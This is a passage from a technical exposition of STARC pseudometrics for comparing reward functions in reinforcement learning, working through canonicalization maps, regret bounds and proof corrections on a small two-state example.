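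The output for R3 is exactly twice the output for R1, so normalisation only has to remove the factor of 2.

The value functions also give the potential used to build R3. Joar Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (which shares its title with the 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate), gives a separate proof, derived with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, that the advantage function of a fixed policy determines the reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution. The proof shapes one reward function so that its value function matches the other's. Shaping with Φ lowers the value function by Φ, so the required potential is the first value function minus the second. The value function of 2·R1 is (½, 3/2) and that of R3 is (−7/2, 3/2), so the difference is (4, 0), the potential that turned 2·R1 into R3.

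### How far is VAL from the smallest output?

Under the unweighted L2 norm, the minimal output for R1 is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), with norm 0.837. The VAL output has norm 0.901 on the possible transitions, about 8% more. The gap is smaller for R2, where the VAL output has norm 0.559 and the minimal output has norm 0.548.

The two outputs for R1 belong to the same class, so shaping one with some potential must give the other. Least squares shaped R1 with (0.4, 0.6) and VAL shaped it with (0.25, 0.75), so the potential that links them is the difference, (0.15, −0.15). Shaping the VAL output with this potential changes the reward for staying in x to −0.125 − 0.075 = −0.2, and the other three entries also match the least-squares output. The potential averages zero over the two start states, so every policy has the same return under both outputs. For MS, the best policy under R1, that return is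 1.

A full reward function for this example has eight entries, however, and over all eight VAL does worse than the minimal map. The minimal map gives the four impossible transitions a reward of zero, while VAL gives each one the output of the possible transition with the same state and action. This doubles the sum of squares and raises the norm to 1.275, which is larger than R1's own norm of 1 when its impossible transitions have reward zero. The larger norm does no harm by itself. Every output of VAL repeats each state–action value |S| times, which multiplies its L2 norm by √|S|, and dividing by the norm cancels this factor.

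In this example, no choice of policy makes VAL agree with the minimal map. In state x, the minimal output for R1 gives both actions a negative reward, −0.2 for staying and −0.1 for moving. No policy can average two negative numbers to zero, so these rewards cannot be advantages under any policy. Changing the weights in the L2 norm does not make the maps agree either, because for any positive weights the minimal map puts zero on impossible transitions and VAL does not.

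The two maps also treat the policies differently. VAL measures everything relative to one policy. The minimal map for the unweighted L2 norm treats all policies alike, as a further construction in Skalse's thesis makes clear. Skalse projects each reward function onto the linear subspace parallel to the set of occupancy measures, which contains every difference between two occupancy measures. The null rewards are exactly the reward functions orthogonal to all these differences, because they give every policy the same return. If the projection is orthogonal, it is therefore the minimal map. For R1, the minimal output equals

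0.8·(SS − SM) + 0.2·(SS − MS),

where each policy's name stands for its occupancy measure. No combination of such differences gives the VAL output.

### Why the policy must stay fixed

The proposition about VAL holds for any policy π, as long as the same policy is used for every reward function. Skalse states this condition in a 2025 online summary of the STARC work. For large environments, the STARC paper adds that π must not change while a neural network learns its value function.

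Suppose we instead use the uniform policy for R1 and the policy SS, which always stays, for R3. Under SS, R3 has V(x) = −4 and V(y) = 4, and its output is (0, 2, 0, −4). If we divide each of the two outputs by its L2 norm, the L2 distance between them is about 0.80. It should be zero, because R1 and R3 rank all policies identically.

Using the optimal value function V* avoids choosing an arbitrary policy, but it does not quite give a canonicalization function, because the optimal policy depends on the reward function. The output is the optimal advantage function, A*, which differs from R by shaping with V* and an average over next states. Skalse's thesis contains a proof, again derived with Farrugia-Roberts, that A* also determines the reward function exactly up to shaping and S′-redistribution. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to the same transformations, because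 Skalse and colleagues define it as choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β·A*), for some positive constant β.

A* fails the linearity condition. The best policy under R1 is MS, with V* = (1, 2), so A* = (−0.5, 0, 0, −1.5). Under −R1 = (0, 0, −1, 0), the agent can avoid the penalty forever, so V* is zero in both states and A* = (0, 0, −1, 0). A linear map would have given (0.5, 0, 0, 1.5), which A* cannot produce because optimal advantages are never positive.

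In the same summary, Skalse says that the linearity requirement keeps the analysis simple and could probably be lifted with some effort. This looks right for A*. Multiplying the reward function by a positive number multiplies A* by the same number. A small change in the reward function changes A* by at most a constant multiple of that change. Applying any ordinary canonicalization function to A* gives the canonical form of the original reward function. Together, these facts imply that a distance that normalises A* would stay within constant factors of a STARC metric, although the theorems as stated do not cover it.

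VAL can take the optimal policy for one reward function and use it for all the others. With the policy MS, it gives (−0.5, 0, 0, −1.5) for R1, the same as A*, but it gives (0.5, 0, 0, 1.5) for −R1, as it should.

### What a different policy changes

Changing the fixed policy from π to π′ changes the output by a shaping term with potential V^π′ − V^π, averaged over next states. The new output is therefore in the same class, and all differences between the returns of policies stay the same. Zero distances also stay zero, so R1 and R3 are at distance zero for every choice of π, as long as both use the same π. The choice of π does affect the size of the outputs and the distance between reward functions that are not equivalent. The last column of the table gives the L2 distance between the outputs for R1 and R2 after dividing each by its L2 norm, which can be at most 2.

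| Fixed policy | VAL(R1) | VAL(R2) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (−0.125, 0.125, 0.625, −0.625) | (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125) | 1.50 |
| SS | (0, 1, 0, −2) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.05 |
| SM | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 |
| MS | (−0.5, 0, 0, −1.5) | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1.70 |
| MM | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.667, 0, −0.333, 0) | 1.70 |

On the possible transitions, the MM row is the zero-move map from the discussion of oblique projections. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so its average advantage there is the advantage of that action, which must be zero. The zero-move map is therefore VAL with the policy that always moves.

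The SS row puts R1 and R2 closest together because, for an agent that otherwise always stays, leaving x once is worth 1 under both reward functions. Under R2 the agent earns the reward for moving, and under R1 it reaches y, where staying is rewarded. The two outputs differ only in the reward for leaving y. Yet the worst-case regret between R1 and R2 is the full range in both directions. Different versions of VAL give distances of 1.05 and 1.70 for this same pair, so comparing distances across versions tells us little.

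Let M be the largest absolute reward in R. For any policy, the value function and the Q-function both lie between −M/(1−γ) and M/(1−γ), so no advantage exceeds 2M/(1−γ) in absolute value. Equivalent reward functions give the same VAL output, so we can take R to be the one with the smallest M. With γ = ½, the output is therefore at most four times as large, in the L∞ norm, as the smallest equivalent reward function, even if the policy is poorly chosen.

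The reward function (−1, 1, 1, −1) reaches this limit. No shaping brings its largest absolute entry below 1. Moving the rewards for staying in x and y closer to zero requires a negative Φ(x) and a positive Φ(y), which raise the reward for moving out of x above 1. Under SS, the value function is (−2, 2) and the output is (0, 4, 0, −4), so the largest absolute entry grows by a factor of four. Under the uniform policy, the value function is zero and the output is the reward function itself. The same construction reaches the limit for any discount rate. At γ = 0.95, which Skalse and colleagues used for their random environments, the factor is 40.

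The SS map stretches (−1, 1, 1, −1) by a factor of four and leaves R2 unchanged, so it changes the angles between reward functions. Normalisation removes the extra length but not the change in angles, which affects the distances between normalised outputs. This is a reason to prefer a policy that mixes its actions, although such a policy does not guarantee a small output in every environment. Skalse and colleagues used the uniform policy in their experiments.

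### Can the value function come from another environment?

After the proof in their Appendix E, Skalse and colleagues remark that the result holds whichever environment we compute V^π in, and suggest using one "designed specifically to make this computation easy". If this were correct, we could replace a complicated simulator with a simple one, which would save a great deal of work because computing the value function is the most computationally demanding part of VAL.

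To test the remark, suppose a second environment has the same states, actions and discount rate as the first but a different transition function. Let V′ be the value function of π in the second environment, and let the outer expectation still use the first environment's transitions. The map is still linear, and its output is still equivalent to R in the first environment because any function of the state can serve as a potential. Shaping also still cancels, because the shaping terms along any trajectory, in either environment, add up to −Φ at the first state. This cancellation requires the two environments to have the same discount rate.

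S′-redistribution, however, does not cancel. Take a reward function that pays 1000 for attempting to stay in x and ending up in y, and nothing else. In the original environment this transition is impossible, so the reward function is equivalent to zero and its canonical form must be zero. Let the second environment be the one in which staying in x slips to y one time in ten. There, staying in x earns 100 on average, so the uniform policy earns 50 per visit to x. Solving

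V′(x) = 50 + ½·(0.45·V′(x) + 0.55·V′(y))

V′(y) = ½·(0.5·V′(x) + 0.5·V′(y))

gives V′(x) ≈ 73.2 and V′(y) ≈ 24.4. The output in the original environment is then about (−36.6, −61.0, −12.2, 12.2) instead of zero.

R1*, the version of R1 with 1000 on this impossible transition, gives every policy the same return as R1 in the original environment. But with V′ in place of V, the outputs for R1 and R1* are about 1.58 apart after normalisation. That is more than the 1.50 that VAL with the uniform policy gives between R1 and R2, which favour different behaviour.

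The remark holds only when V′ is the same as the original value function, so it adds nothing. If the two environments give different next-state probabilities for some state and action, there is a reward function Z that is zero for every other state and action, and that averages over next states to 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. If π ever takes that action in that state, V′ is positive there. A non-zero potential always leaves a non-zero shaping term after averaging, so the output for Z is not zero and the map is not a canonicalization function. If π never takes any action on which the environments differ, V′ is the same as the original value function. For example, the policy MM never chooses to stay, so the slip doesn't change its value function.

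Averaging the reward over next states in the first environment and then computing its value in the second handles S′-redistribution but does not fully remove potential shaping. For example, the reward function (−1, −3, 1, 3) is the pure shaping term for the potential (2, −2), so its value function should be (−2, 2). If we treat it as a function of state and action and compute its value under the uniform policy in the second environment, we get about (−1.85, 2.05), and the output for staying in x is about −0.07 instead of zero. The potential must depend on the transition function of the environment in which we are comparing reward functions, because the class of null rewards depends on that transition function.

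The remark directly follows a proof that covers shaping but not S′-redistribution, which may explain the slip. In the later thesis, Skalse repeats the proof, adds that S′-redistribution also leaves the output unchanged, and omits the remark.

The mistake does not affect the proposition, which uses one environment throughout, but it matters to anyone comparing reward functions in an environment other than the one in which they learnt them. In the main text, Skalse and colleagues recommend using the new environment's transitions in that case. The value function must also come from the new environment, so a value function from training will not work. Any policy is still allowed, including one chosen because its value function is easy to estimate in the new environment.

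## Why does a small distance guarantee low regret?

Canonicalization does not remove differences in scale, so the output for R3 is still twice the output for R1. The remaining steps of a STARC metric remove this difference and then measure a distance.

Skalse and colleagues build a STARC metric from three parts:

- a canonicalization function c
- a norm n on the outputs of c
- a metric m that is *admissible*, meaning that it stays within constant factors of some norm

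The *standardised* form of a reward function R is

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)),

and the distance between two reward functions is d(R1, R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2)).

If c(R) is the zero reward, we cannot divide by its norm, so the definition sets s(R) to the zero reward as well. This happens exactly when R gives every policy the same return, and such a reward function is called *trivial*. After standardisation, every non-trivial reward function has norm 1 under n. If n and m both use the L2 norm, for example, a trivial reward function is at distance 1 from every non-trivial one, and a non-trivial R is at distance 2 from −R.

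Any norm can serve as m. The angle between two standardised reward functions also works, if we set the angle between the zero reward and any other reward to 90 degrees. The angle is not a metric on the set of all reward functions because it ignores length. But two standardised reward functions that point in the same direction are identical, so ignoring length causes no problem for them.

A distance of zero means that s(R1) = s(R2). For non-trivial reward functions, this implies that c(R1) = k·c(R2) for some positive k. Since c is linear, k·c(R2) = c(k·R2), so R1 is equivalent to k·R2, and R1 and R2 have the same policy ordering. The argument also works in reverse, so reward functions with the same policy ordering are at distance zero. A STARC metric is therefore a *pseudometric*, which behaves like an ordinary distance except that different reward functions, such as R1 and R3, can be at distance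 zero.

### The range is a norm on the canonical rewards

The range is a natural choice for n because regret is also measured relative to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range is a norm on the outputs of c.

The range is not a norm on the set of all reward functions, because a norm must be positive for everything except zero. The shaping reward (−1, −3, 1, 3) is not zero, but every policy earns 0 under it, so its range is 0. Canonicalization removes these cases. If an output of c has range zero, it gives every policy the same return, so it is equivalent to the zero reward, and the only output of c equivalent to the zero reward is the zero reward itself.

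The other conditions are easier to check. Multiplying a reward function by k multiplies its range by |k|, because a negative k only swaps the best and worst policies. The range of a sum is at most the sum of the ranges, because no policy's return under R + Q can be higher than the sum of the best returns under R and Q, or lower than the sum of the worst. In the two-state example, R1 + R2 has range 2, while R1 and R2 have ranges 1.5 and 1.

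Equivalent reward functions have the same range, so we can compute the range from the original reward function, whichever canonicalization we use. This requires solving two planning problems, one to find the best policy and one to find the worst.

### What soundness promises

Skalse and colleagues call a pseudometric d *sound* if there is a positive constant U such that, for all reward functions R1 and R2 and all policies π1 and π2 with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

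J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · range(R1) · d(R1, R2).

The left-hand side is the regret under R1. Their first main theorem states that every STARC metric is sound.

We must fix U before choosing the reward functions or the policies, though U may depend on the environment and on the choice of c, n and m. If U could also depend on R1 and R2, almost any distance would qualify, because regret never exceeds the range, so U = 1/d(R1, R2) would always work when the distance is positive.

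The inequality must also hold for every pair of policies, including random ones. Let R4 = R1 + 0.1·R2 = (0, 0.1, 1, 0). R1 and R4 have the same optimal policy, MS, so a guarantee that covered only optimal policies would allow any distance between them, including zero. However, they rank some other policies differently. The policy that always stays in x and stays in y with probability 2/11 earns 0.1 under both reward functions, while MM earns 0.1 under R4 but 0 under R1. An agent optimising R4 could therefore switch from this policy to MM and lose 0.1 under R1, which is 0.067 of R1's range.

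That is the worst case for this pair. If K is a policy's return under R2, its return under R4 is J1 + 0.1·K. If the switch does not lower the return under R4, the loss in J1 is at most 0.1 times the gain in K. K ranges from 0 to 1 over all policies, so it can gain at most 1, and the loss in J1 is at most 0.1.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A distance that is 0 when two reward functions have the same policy ordering and 1 otherwise is sound with U = 1, but it assigns a tiny error the same value as a complete reversal. Excluding such distances requires a lower bound on regret as well.

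### The proof, one constant at a time

The proof compares the returns of the standardised reward functions and then converts the result back to the original scale.

*Close rewards give close returns.* Let A and B be two reward functions whose values differ by at most δ on every transition, so that δ is their L∞ distance. Following any policy, the agent's rewards under A and B differ by at most δ at the first step, γδ at the next, and so on. The total is at most δ/(1−γ), so

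|J_A(π) − J_B(π)| ≤ L∞(A − B) / (1−γ).

A similar bound, K_p·p(A − B), holds for any other norm p, because any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other. K_p depends on p and γ. For the unweighted L1 and L2 norms, K_p can still be 1/(1−γ), since no entry of a vector exceeds its L1 or L2 norm. K_p becomes large if p puts very little weight on some transition.

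*Close returns limit regret.* Suppose the returns under A and B differ by at most g for every policy, and that B ranks π2 at least as high as π1. Then

J_A(π1) ≤ J_B(π1) + g ≤ J_B(π2) + g ≤ J_A(π2) + 2g.

An agent that moves from π1 to π2 therefore loses at most 2g under A. The factor of 2 arises because the value under B can be lower than the value under A for π1 and higher for π2.

Now let A = s(R1) and B = s(R2). Standardisation does not change the ordering of policies, so s(R2) also ranks π2 at least as high as π1. The metric m may not be a norm, but it is admissible, so p(s(R1) − s(R2)) ≤ K_m·d(R1, R2) for some norm p and constant K_m. The regret under s(R1) is therefore at most 2·K_p·K_m·d(R1, R2).

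*Undo the normalization.* To get s(R1) from R1, we shifted all returns by the same amount and divided them by n(c(R1)). The shift disappears when we subtract one return from another, so

J1(π1) − J1(π2) = n(c(R1)) · [regret under s(R1)].

If c(R1) = 0, both sides are zero. The STARC paper makes a small error in its proof of this step by assuming that every non-zero reward function has a non-zero canonical form. The shaping reward (−1, −3, 1, 3) is a counterexample. Skalse and Abate instead separate the cases by whether c(R) is zero, which fixes the proof without changing the theorem.

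*Replace the norm by the range.* Both n and the range are norms on the outputs of c, so there is a constant K_s such that n(c(R)) ≤ K_s·range(R) for every R. Putting the steps together gives the soundness inequality with

U = 2·K_p·K_m·K_s.

The last step requires c to remove both shaping and S′-redistribution. If some trivial reward function had a non-zero canonical form, n would be positive while the range was zero, so no K_s could exist. This is why EPIC has only a weaker regret bound, which is relative to the L2 norm of R1 instead of its range.

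The table gives the constants for two STARC metrics in the two-state example. The first uses VAL with the uniform policy, divides by the range and measures the L∞ distance. The second, the standard metric in Skalse's thesis, uses the minimal map for the L2 norm, divides by the L2 norm and takes half the L2 distance, so distances lie between 0 and 1.

| Constant | What it converts | Depends on | VAL, range, L∞ | Minimal map, L2, half L2 |
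|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_p | Distance in the norm p into a gap in returns | p, γ | 2 | 2 |
| K_m | Distance under m into distance under p | m, p | 1 | 2 |
| K_s | Range into the norm n of the canonical reward | n, c and the environment | 1 | 0.558 |
| U = 2·K_p·K_m·K_s | Distance into regret as a fraction of the range | All of these | 4 | 4.46 |

The largest ratio of L2 norm to range among the outputs of the minimal map is 0.558. R1 attains it, with norm 0.837 and range 1.5.

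K_s can be much larger in other environments. Suppose the agent starts in a state z once in a thousand episodes and never returns to it, and its reward depends only on whether it takes an action in z with reward 1 or another with reward 0. Both actions lead to the same next state. The range is then 0.001, but VAL with the uniform policy gives the two actions rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, so K_s is at least 500 if n is the L∞ norm. If n is the range instead, K_s is 1, but the standardised rewards in z are 500 and −500, so a small disagreement about z produces a large distance.

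### The explicit bound

If n is the range and m is the L∞ distance, K_m and K_s are both 1, and K_p is 1/(1−γ). For any canonicalization function, the soundness inequality becomes

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · range(R1) · L∞(s(R1) − s(R2)).

With γ = 1/2, the constant is 4, so a distance of at most 0.0125 guarantees that the agent loses at most 5% of the range.

We can check the inequality on R1 and R4, using VAL with the uniform policy. The canonical form of R1 is (−0.125, 0.125, 0.625, −0.625), and its range is 1.5. By linearity, the canonical form of R4 is that of R1 plus a tenth of that of R2, which is (−0.1625, 0.1625, 0.6125, −0.6125). The range of R4 is 1.55, because MS earns 1.55 and SM earns 0. Dividing by the ranges gives

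s(R1) = (−0.0833, 0.0833, 0.4167, −0.4167)

s(R4) = (−0.1048, 0.1048, 0.3952, −0.3952).

Every entry differs by 0.0215, so the L∞ distance is 0.0215. The bound is 4 × 0.0215 = 0.086. The true worst-case regret is 0.067, as calculated above.

The gap between 0.086 and 0.067 comes from overlap between the two policies' occupancy measures. The regret under s(R1) is at most the dot product of s(R1) − s(R4) with the occupancy measure of π1 minus that of π2. The constant 4 allows for two policies that never make the same transition. Each policy's visits add up to 2, so the absolute differences between their visits add up to 4. In the worst case for R1 and R4, the occupancy measures are (1.45, 0, 0.1, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Both policies sometimes move out of y, so the absolute differences add up to only 3.1, and 3.1 × 0.0215 = 0.067.

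The constant 4 cannot be lowered for this metric, because some pairs of reward functions reach the bound exactly. Let R5 = (1.3, 0, −0.7, 0) be the true reward function and let the agent optimise R6 = (1, 0, −1, 0). Both have range 3. Their VAL outputs differ by 0.15 in every entry, so the distance is 0.05 and the bound is 0.2. Under R6, SS and MM both earn 0, so an agent may switch from SS to MM. Under R5, SS earns 0.6 and MM earns 0, so the switch loses 0.6 out of a range of 3, which equals the bound of 0.2.

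The bound gives no information when reward functions are far apart. The standardised forms of R1 and R2 under VAL are 0.542 apart in the L∞ norm, which gives a bound of 2.17. Regret can never exceed the range, so a bound is only useful if it is below 1. No reward function equivalent to R1/1.5 − R2 has L∞ norm below 0.5, so the bound is at least 2 for every canonicalization c. For R1 and R2 the regret is the full range, so no valid bound could be below 1.

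The explicit bound is informative only when the distance is below (1−γ)/2. This threshold is 0.25 in the example and 0.025 at γ = 0.95, the value Skalse and colleagues use in their random environments. It is less strict than it looks, because standardised rewards can also become small as γ approaches 1. If an agent can earn a reward at every step, each reward must be of order 1−γ for the total range to be 1. Rewards in rarely visited states do not have to shrink, so the bound is weakest when two reward functions disagree about such states.

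The same inequality holds for trivial reward functions. If R2 is trivial, it ranks every policy equally, so the agent may switch from the best policy under R1 to the worst and lose the full range of R1's returns. The bound must therefore be at least 1 in this case. The distance from R1 to the zero reward is 0.417, the largest absolute entry of s(R1), which gives a bound of 1.67.

### Why a minimal canonicalization tightens the bound

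Skalse and colleagues introduced minimal canonicalizations to get tighter bounds, but their soundness proof never uses minimality. Skalse's thesis comes closer to linking the two when it discusses the largest factor by which c can increase the norm of a reward function. This factor is 1 for an orthogonal projection, such as the minimal map for an L2 norm, and larger for a non-orthogonal one. For VAL with the uniform policy in the two-state example, it is 1.12, counting only the four possible transitions. But the factor compares n(c(R)) with n(R), not with the range of policy returns, so a smaller factor tightens bounds like EPIC's without directly improving the soundness bound.

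There is a direct argument if we divide by the range. R and c(R) have the same range, so every canonicalization function divides R1 by the same number and R2 by the same number. By linearity,

s(R1) − s(R2) = c( R1/range(R1) − R2/range(R2) ).

The reward function inside the brackets does not depend on c. The distance is therefore the norm of one canonical reward, whichever norm we use. If c is minimal for that norm, no other canonicalization function gives a smaller distance for any pair of reward functions. The constant 2·K_p is the same for every c, so a minimal c also gives the smallest bound.

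If we divide by the L2 norm of c(R) instead, the divisor depends on the canonicalization function and the argument fails. The table compares R1 and R2 under four maps. To make the maps comparable, we compute the L2 norms and distances over only the four possible transitions.

| Canonicalization | L2 distance, dividing by the range | L2 distance, dividing by the L2 norm | Regret bound for the previous column |
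|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal for L2 | 0.863 | 1.56 | 3.48 |
| VAL, uniform policy | 0.870 | 1.50 | 3.60 |
| VAL, always stay | 1.37 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| VAL, always move | 1.20 | 1.70 | 5.07 |

When we divide by the range, the minimal map necessarily gives the smallest distance, but the distance for VAL with the uniform policy is less than 1% larger. If we include the impossible transitions, the distance for VAL with the uniform policy rises to 1.23, while the minimal map's stays at 0.863. When we divide by the L2 norm, the order reverses, with distances of 1.56 for the minimal map, 1.50 for VAL with the uniform policy and 1.05 for VAL with the policy that always stays.

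The smaller distances do not give better guarantees, because K_s changes too. VAL with the policy that always stays has K_s = 1.49, compared with 0.558 for the minimal map, so its bound is the loosest of the four. The minimal map gives the tightest bound for R1 and R2, but this follows from its definition only when every map divides by the same numbers. All four bounds are well above 1, so for this pair they are only useful for comparing the maps.

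The guarantee also applies only to the norm for which the map is minimal. If we divide by the range and measure the L∞ distance between R1 and R2, the minimal map for L2 gives 0.567, worse than the 0.542 from VAL with the uniform policy. No linear map is minimal for the L∞ norm in this environment, so no single canonicalization function makes the explicit bound tightest for every pair of reward functions.

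## Does a large distance mean that high regret is possible?

A small distance under a sound metric guarantees low regret, but soundness alone does not imply that a large distance makes high regret possible. For example, the sound metric that takes only the values 0 and 1 puts R1 and R4 = (0, 0.1, 1, 0) at distance 1, although an agent optimising R4 can lose at most 6.7% of the range of R1. A researcher who relied on this metric would reject almost every learnt reward function, including very good ones.

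To rule out such false alarms, Skalse and colleagues add a second requirement. A pseudometric d is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all reward functions R1 and R2, some pair of policies satisfies J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) and

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · range(R1) · d(R1, R2).

Soundness limits the regret of every pair of policies to U·d, as a fraction of the range of R1, while completeness guarantees that at least one pair has regret of at least L·d. If d has both properties, the worst-case regret lies between L·d and U·d.

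The definition also requires d(R1, R2) = 0 whenever R1 and R2 are both trivial. In that case both sides of the inequality are zero whatever d is, so without this condition the zero reward and the shaping reward (−1, −3, 1, 3) could be at distance 1000. If only R1 is trivial, no extra condition is necessary, because the inequality must also hold with R1 and R2 swapped. Since regret cannot exceed the range, the swapped inequality forces d to be at most 1/L.

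Completeness alone is as easy to achieve as soundness alone. A distance that is zero between all reward functions is complete for every L.

An earlier result makes it plausible that both can hold at once. Skalse's thesis calls two reward functions *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and proves that this happens only if they order policies the same way or at least one of them is trivial. So two nontrivial reward functions that order policies differently must conflict on some change of policy, and completeness implies that the conflict grows at least in proportion to the distance.

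### The shape of the set of policies

The proof of completeness uses occupancy measures, whose dot product with the reward function is the return. Together they form a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corner points. This polytope lies in a flat space of |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, the same number as the space of canonicalized rewards.

In the two-state example this number is 2, so we can draw the whole set. Its corners are the four deterministic policies. We put SS at the origin, run the vertical axis towards MM, and run the horizontal axis in the direction from MS to SM, which is perpendicular to the vertical axis. With Euclidean distance between occupancy measures, the corners are at the following positions.

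| Policy | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 0 | 0 |
| SM | 1.118 | 0.5 |
| MS | −1.118 | 0.5 |
| MM | 0 | 2 |

The shape is a kite, and every policy, including the random ones, is a point in it.

Each reward function can be drawn as an arrow in the same plane by projecting it onto the plane. This projection is also the reward function's minimal output for the unweighted L2 norm. The arrow is (−0.671, −0.5) for R1 and (−0.224, 0.5) for R2. When an agent changes policy, its return changes by the dot product of the arrow and the agent's step across the kite. The step from SS to MS is (−1.118, 0.5), so the return under R1 changes by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, as it should.

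Policies with the same return under a reward function lie on a line perpendicular to its arrow. Two non-trivial reward functions therefore order policies the same way exactly when their arrows point in the same direction, and the angle between the arrows measures how much their orderings differ.

### From an angle to a loss

Let θ be the angle between the arrows of R1 and R2. The proof of completeness looks for a step across the polytope that R2 regards as neutral and that loses as much as possible under R1. Such a step is perpendicular to the arrow of R2. If θ is at most 90 degrees, a perpendicular step of length ε can change the return under R1 by

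(length of R1's arrow) · ε · sin θ.

The polytope may be long in one direction and thin in another, so the maximum step length can depend on the direction, which in turn depends on R2. The proof therefore uses a ball inside the polytope, because a ball allows a step as long as its diameter in any direction. Such a ball exists because the occupancy measures contain an open set of the flat space they lie in. The same fact was used earlier to show which changes preserve the policy ordering.

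The largest circle inside the kite has diameter 1.445. R4's arrow is at an angle of 3.7 degrees to R1's, which has length 0.837. Two opposite points on the circle therefore have the same return under R4 but differ by 0.837 × 1.445 × sin 3.7° ≈ 0.078 under R1, which is 5.2% of the range. The true worst case is larger, at 6.7%, because the circle does not reach the edge of the kite everywhere.

This argument fails when θ is more than 90 degrees, because sin θ then decreases. If R2 = −R1, the angle is 180 degrees and every step that is neutral under R2 is also neutral under R1, so the chosen pair of policies has no regret, although the true regret is the full range. The proofs in the STARC paper and in section 4.6 of the thesis both use a pair with equal returns under R2 at every angle. They assume that a larger θ always brings the arrow of R1 closer to the direction of the step, which is only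 true up to 90 degrees.

The theorem still holds with the same constant after a simple repair. When θ is more than 90 degrees, the repair is to choose the two policies at opposite ends of the ball along R1's arrow. Moving from the better policy to the worse one under R1 raises the return under R2, so the definition allows the switch. The switch loses the arrow's length times ε, which is the most that any step within the ball can lose. R1 and R2 are 102.6 degrees apart, and for them the switch loses 1.21, or 81% of the range, while the true worst case is 100%.

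### What the thesis changes in the proof

Skalse's thesis corrects several smaller errors in the paper's argument. The paper treats the set of standardised reward functions as convex, although it is only the surface of a convex set, plus the origin. The paper also reverses a bound on an angle, writing "no greater" where the proof requires "no smaller". In the last step, it writes an equality for the regret where only an inequality holds.

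The thesis also reorganises two parts, and deals with trivial reward functions at the start. If only R2 is trivial, the regret can reach the full range, so it is enough that L·d never exceeds 1.

The other change is to the argument that the projection turning canonical rewards into arrows is one-to-one. The proof needs this because otherwise two rewards with different orderings could share an arrow. The paper argues that different canonical rewards order policies differently unless they differ by scale. The thesis instead proves that projecting onto the subspace parallel to the occupancy measures is itself a canonicalization function, so each equivalence class has exactly one arrow. Each class also has exactly one canonical reward under any canonicalization function, so canonical rewards and arrows correspond one to one.

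### The constants in the lower bound

The proof starts from the distance d, so it must convert d into an angle and convert the length of the arrow into the range. This gives

L = (2/π) · ε · ℓ1 · ℓ2 · ℓ3.

- ε is the diameter of a ball inside the polytope.
- ℓ1 converts the distance into an angle between the standardised reward functions.
- ℓ2 converts that angle into the angle between the arrows.
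- ℓ3 is the smallest ratio of the length of an arrow to the range of its reward function.

The factor 2/π comes from replacing sin x by the straight line 2x/π, which lies below it up to 90 degrees.

The constant ℓ1 is positive because the normalisation step puts every non-trivial reward function on the surface of the unit ball of the norm n. This ball is bounded and convex and has the origin in its interior, so its surface cannot run almost straight outwards. Points that are far apart on the surface therefore cannot be in nearly the same direction from the origin. However, ℓ1 becomes small if the ball is much longer in some directions than in others.

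The constant ℓ2 depends on the canonicalization function. If the function's output space is tilted relative to the polytope, projecting onto the polytope's plane can shrink angles. The proof shows that this multiplies an angle by no less than the ratio of the projection's smallest stretching factor to its largest. For the minimal map with the unweighted L2 norm, there is no tilt and ℓ2 = 1. The table gives ℓ2 for four maps in the two-state example, with the L2 norm as the normalizer and half the L2 distance as the metric.

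| Canonicalization | ℓ2 | L |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal for L2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| VAL, uniform policy | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| VAL, always move | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| VAL, always stay | 0.45 | 0.29 |

For the minimal map, the formula simplifies to L = ε/D, where D is the greatest distance between two occupancy measures. The factors of π cancel because the halved L2 distance is sin(θ/2), the largest ℓ1 the proof allows is π/2, and ℓ3 is 1/D. In the kite, D is the distance from SM to MS, 2.236, so L = 1.445/2.236 = 0.65. The halved L2 distance between R1 and R4 is 0.032. With this L and the upper constant of 4.46, the worst-case regret must be between 2.1% and 14.4% of the range. The actual value is 6.7%.

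We can also use the picture to lower the upper constant U from 4.46 to 2.49. No step across the kite is longer than 2.236, so for angles up to 90 degrees, regret is at most the arrow's length times 2.236 · sin θ.

### Rarely reached states

The ratio ε/D can be tiny. Suppose we add a state z to the example. The agent starts in z with probability 0.001 and otherwise starts in x or y with equal probability. Both actions in z lead to x. The total visits to z are 0.001 under every policy, so policies that differ only in z are at most 0.0014 apart. The ball's diameter cannot exceed that distance, and L falls to about 0.0006.

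This is a weakness of the distance, not just of the proof. Let R7 agree with R1 everywhere except that it also gives a reward of 1 for choosing to stay in z. Choosing to stay adds at most 0.001 to the return under R7, so an agent optimising R7 never loses more than 0.001 under R1, which is 0.07% of the range. The minimal outputs of R1 and R7 agree on x and y, but in z they are (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). The distance between R1 and R7 is 0.34, more than ten times the 0.032 between R1 and R4, even though the regret for R4 is a hundred times greater. So no valid L for this metric in this environment can be above 0.002.

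The distance does not depend on how rare z is, because neither the minimal map nor the L2 norm uses the start distribution. Raising the probability of starting in z from one in a thousand to one in three leaves the distance at 0.34 but greatly increases the possible loss.

States far from the start have a similar effect because of discounting. At γ = 1/2, a state that takes at least ten steps to reach receives at most 0.002 discounted visits under any policy.

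### Any two sound and complete distances are equivalent

Suppose d1 and d2 are both sound and complete, with constants L1, U1 and L2, U2. Completeness of d1 and soundness of d2 apply to the same worst-case regret, so

L1 · range(R1) · d1(R1, R2) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U2 · range(R1) · d2(R1, R2).

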